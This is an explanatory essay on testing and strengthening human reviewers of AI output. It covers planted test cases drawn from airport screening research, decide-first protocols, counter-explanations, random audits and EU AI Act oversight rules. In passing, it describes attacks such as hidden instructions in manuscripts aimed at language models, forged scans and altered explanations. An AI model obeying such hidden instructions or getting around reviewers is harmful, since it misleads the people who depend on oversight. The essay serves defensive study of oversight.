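Many airports test luggage screeners using threat image projection. The system inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the system inserted an item. If it did, she examines the X-ray again with the item removed. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag itself.

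The planted images are also meant to improve detection. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never do. A good model's mistakes are rare too, so a reviewer who checks its answers has the same difficulty.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners' scores on planted images reflect their ability to detect real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get bags containing real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who detected more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener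 with an average pass rate of 79 percent, that would mean a rise to about 85 percent.

However, screeners detected planted images more often than real items, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean a screener would find 90 percent of real bombs. The data also can't show how much the planted images improved detection, because every screener saw them. Average scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise the images.

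An employer who wants to judge individuals needs a lot of planted cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If one set of cases has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number of images would raise reliability to about 0.82 (2 × 0.7 / 1.7), enough for decisions that affect someone's job. By the last half-year, most screeners scored so high that they were harder to tell apart. Reaching 0.8 then took 324 images, and 82 percent of the screeners hadn't seen that many.

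### Why reviewers must not recognise the planted cases

If a reviewer knows that a case is a test, she will probably check it more carefully than usual, and her score will then be a poor measure of her ordinary work. In the lung scan experiment by Mirsky and colleagues, radiologists accepted fewer forged tumours after being warned about the attack, even though the warning didn't identify which scans were forged.

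Reviewers may also recognise a planted case from its appearance. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners examine 600 planted images. About one image in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to its surroundings. Odd angles made the items easier to find, but seeming to pass through other objects had no clear effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the badly aligned items, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7. The distortion is small, but cruder planted cases could cause a larger one, and reviewers might start looking for signs of planting instead of danger.

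Staff can know that their employer plants test cases without knowing which ones are planted, as the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study did. Buser and colleagues still advise airports to keep running covert tests, because a screener may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the screen shows that the system hasn't planted anything.

The X-ray machines in that study had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners weren't reviewing a model's answer. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists would overrule a fooled model has to plant a wrong answer too. It could insert a mammogram with a known cancer and display "normal" beside it, or a cancer-free one with a false alert and a plausible outline. The display should look exactly as it would in a real attack.

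The reading time would be modest. At the median times from the German screening study, 100 planted mammograms would take a radiologist from 27 minutes, if the software tagged them all normal, to just under three hours, if it showed an alert on each. But if the hospital planted cases at the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, she would have to read about 3,400 examinations to see 100 of them. The hospital would also have to remove each planted case before staff tried to recall the fictitious patient.

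Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI agents' output in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes. Reviewers might also learn to score well without reviewing better, for instance by rejecting anything doubtful.

Planted errors allow quicker feedback than ordinary work does. A radiologist can learn at once that she missed a planted tumour, instead of at the patient's next screening. But a series of silly planted errors could make her distrust a good model, so she also needs to know that the hospital, not the model, made them.

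### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who records her own judgement first can't simply adopt the model's answer as her starting point. Mitchell and colleagues add that this leaves a record of what she thought, which an auditor can compare with her final decision. When there are only two possible answers, and a reviewer who agrees with the model doesn't change her mind, the chance that she accepts a wrong answer is

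P(same mistake at first) + P(right at first) × P(switches to the model's answer).

The record lets a hospital measure the two parts separately. Training in reading images might reduce the first, while the second depends on how much the model influences her.

The evidence for having people answer before they see the model's answer is mixed. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, fewer doctors deferred to the model when they answered first, but their final accuracy was not significantly different. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), every participant answered first. When doctors had recently reported high trust in the AI system, they still gave up their own diagnosis in 26 percent of the cases where the system was wrong, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower.

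A radiologist who would miss a visible tumour 5 percent of the time on her own, and who switched as often as these doctors did, would accept a false "normal" about 30 percent of the time when her trust was high and 13 percent when it was lower. These figures are only an illustration, because the doctors were diagnosing written cases of invented patients.

The main drawback of having a radiologist judge every mammogram before seeing the model's answer is that she can't save time on the ones it considers normal. The German screening software avoids much of this lost time by holding back only its alerts. But an attacker who wants a tumour missed will try to produce a false "normal" tag, which the radiologist can see before she has formed a view.

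### Pauses and reasons for doubt

Srinivasan and Thomason tested several ways of making people reconsider an AI system's answer. Each participant worked through 30 problems, which were medical diagnoses for doctors and school science questions for everyone else. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI system to control how often it was right. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

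When someone's trust was above 8, the system added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent in moments of high trust. Total inappropriate reliance, which adds the rate of accepting wrong answers to the rate of rejecting right ones, fell by 19 to 36 percent. The larger reduction of up to 38 percent in the paper's abstract came from giving people with low trust explanations that supported the system's answer, mainly to stop them rejecting correct answers. Those explanations don't help a reviewer who trusts a fooled model too much.

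Timing also mattered. Counter-explanations were less useful when people saw them on every problem, and in one version of the science task, high-trust decisions were worse with them than with no intervention. A hospital that wanted to show them only at the right moments would need to know how much its radiologists trusted the model. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to report their trust. When they tried to estimate it from the record of each session instead, none of the methods they tried reliably identified when trust was very high or very low.

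They also tested a ten-second pause between showing the system's answer and allowing a final decision, imposed when participants' trust was high. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, but they tested it only on the science questions, not with doctors. In the German screening study, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination tagged normal, so ten more seconds would add considerably to the reading time.

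Making the reviewer pause before deciding has one advantage over showing a counter-explanation, which gives reasons to doubt the system's output. An attacker who controls the explanation software could replace strong reasons with weak ones, but a pause has no content to alter. Neither measure gives the reviewer new evidence about the case, so both help most when the reviewer could have spotted the mistake by looking longer.

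### Evidence that the attacker didn't supply

A referee can't notice hidden instructions in a manuscript if her screen shows only the printed page. Software could show her the text that the language model received and highlight anything not visible on the page. Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly recommend labelling outside content and recording its source, so that an analyst can see when a reassuring sentence in a summary came from an unknown website.

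Showing a reviewer exactly what the model received works for text because a person can read the sentence and understand what it is for. A radiologist would learn nothing useful from seeing the exact pixel values. With AI agents the difficulty is quantity, as Mitchell and colleagues describe long records of plans, tool use and intermediate output that appear faster than people can review them. Showing a reviewer everything the agent read may therefore make it harder to find the one line that matters.

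To detect a forged mammogram, a reviewer needs evidence beyond the image itself, such as an earlier scan or a digital signature added by the scanner, which would show whether the file had changed since it was signed. But a signature cannot reveal false information that was there before signing. An applicant can sign a loan application that contains an invented income, and the bank can discover this only from an employer or a tax record. Further checks take time and may burden the patient or customer, so organisations will probably reserve them for decisions with serious consequences. The attacker must also be unable to alter the additional evidence. If last year's scan is on the same compromised server as the new one, the attacker may have changed both.

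Automated conformity checks, which test whether an answer fits its explanation, can do some of the screening before a case reaches a person. The results of Nanda and colleagues on images from ten classes suggest that such a check and a reviewer complement each other, since a perturbation small enough for the reviewer to miss will usually fail the check. However, some answers produced without an attack also fail and need human review.

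McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the model's saliency map with a prediction of where a person would look. A large difference might indicate a manipulated image, but it might also mean that the model is faulty or that the object doesn't stand out. They report no results yet, and they note that attackers can also fool models of human attention.

### Checking cases that nobody flagged

All these measures depend on the case reaching a reviewer. To find attacks that the model has confidently labelled normal, an organisation can have people review a random sample of the cases it would otherwise accept. The attacker can influence the model's score but not a random draw. If people audit a share a of these cases and recognise an attack with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k attacks is

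1 − (1 − a × d)^k.

If an organisation audits a random 2 percent of cases and its reviewers recognise 80 percent of the attacks they see, it has a 1.6 percent chance of discovering any single attack. Over 50 attacks, it has a 55 percent chance of catching at least one. Random audits are therefore useful against a fraudster who submits many false claims, but they offer almost no protection to a patient whose mammogram has been altered in a single attack.

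Buser and colleagues mention that national airport regulations may similarly require staff to search a set percentage of bags by hand, in addition to using planted images. Audits also provide information that flagged cases can't. In the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, a random sample of accepted pages would have given an estimate of how many attackers had fooled the detector completely.

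Even a small audit can add a lot of work when the model flags few cases. In the earlier example of a bank with 10,000 payments a day, the model flagged 200. Auditing 2 percent of the other 9,800 would add 196 payments and almost double the investigators' work.

### Limits on workload

Adding work is risky because attention declines quickly. In a study of airport screeners described by the Zurich security research centre CASRA (2018), detection of planted images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar rotation, along with enforced breaks and shifts, for people who supervise AI agents. They also recommend that reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI, to keep the skills they would need if the model failed. Nobody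 has established the right interval for reading mammograms or approving an agent's actions, so an organisation would have to look for a decline in its own planted-case results.

Shorter sessions require more staff or fewer reviews. A limit on cases per person also requires a rule for any excess cases. Holding these cases is safer than accepting them automatically, because an attacker who fills the queue can then only delay decisions.

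### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used for credit assessment or built into medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

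These requirements cover many of the conditions for good review, but Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't mention testing reviewers with wrong answers. Awareness is also a weak safeguard. Altered ChatGPT advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training in evaluating AI output. Some of the conditions for good review are also outside the provider's control. The company that sells mammography software designs the screen, but the hospital decides how many images a radiologist reads in an hour.

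Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The article also lists attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. The list, reproduced by another firm, Mishcon de Reya, includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't include rewriting the explanation beside a correct or mistaken answer, but an outsider who did that would arguably be altering the system's output. A bank that disguised its own unfair credit model wouldn't be an unauthorised third party, so other rules would have to cover that case.

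Neither set of duties applies yet to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the start because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were running late. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The amended *Article 113* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028. Most mammography software presumably falls into this second group.

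The same regulation weakened a separate training duty. Providers and organisations that use AI originally had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Can a rule demand what people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often can't do what oversight rules require, and that mandating oversight anyway can make a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can point to the official who approves each decision, and blame her if she misses a problem. Much of the evidence on automation bias supports the first claim. Writing about AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that official frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

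One reply is to tie the duty to demonstrated performance. Aviation already does this to some extent. Buser and colleagues note that the EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, and that they often have to requalify before returning to work. A regulator could similarly let a hospital count a radiologist's review as a safeguard only while she and her colleagues catch enough of the errors planted in the model's output during tests at normal workload. If nearly everyone failed, the hospital would have reason to blame the task rather than the staff. It would then have to change the display, reduce the workload or stop using the model for those decisions.

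Scoring reviewers individually would be hard for small organisations, since even a busy airport struggled to show most screeners enough images to score them fairly. Scoring a whole team together would need fewer cases per person but could hide one weak reviewer.

Performance tests also can't fully answer Green's objection. A judge might catch every planted error in a bail model's predictions and still approve decisions that treat black and white defendants differently, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. Someone has to compare decisions across many defendants to find that fault, and needs the authority to withdraw the model if they do.
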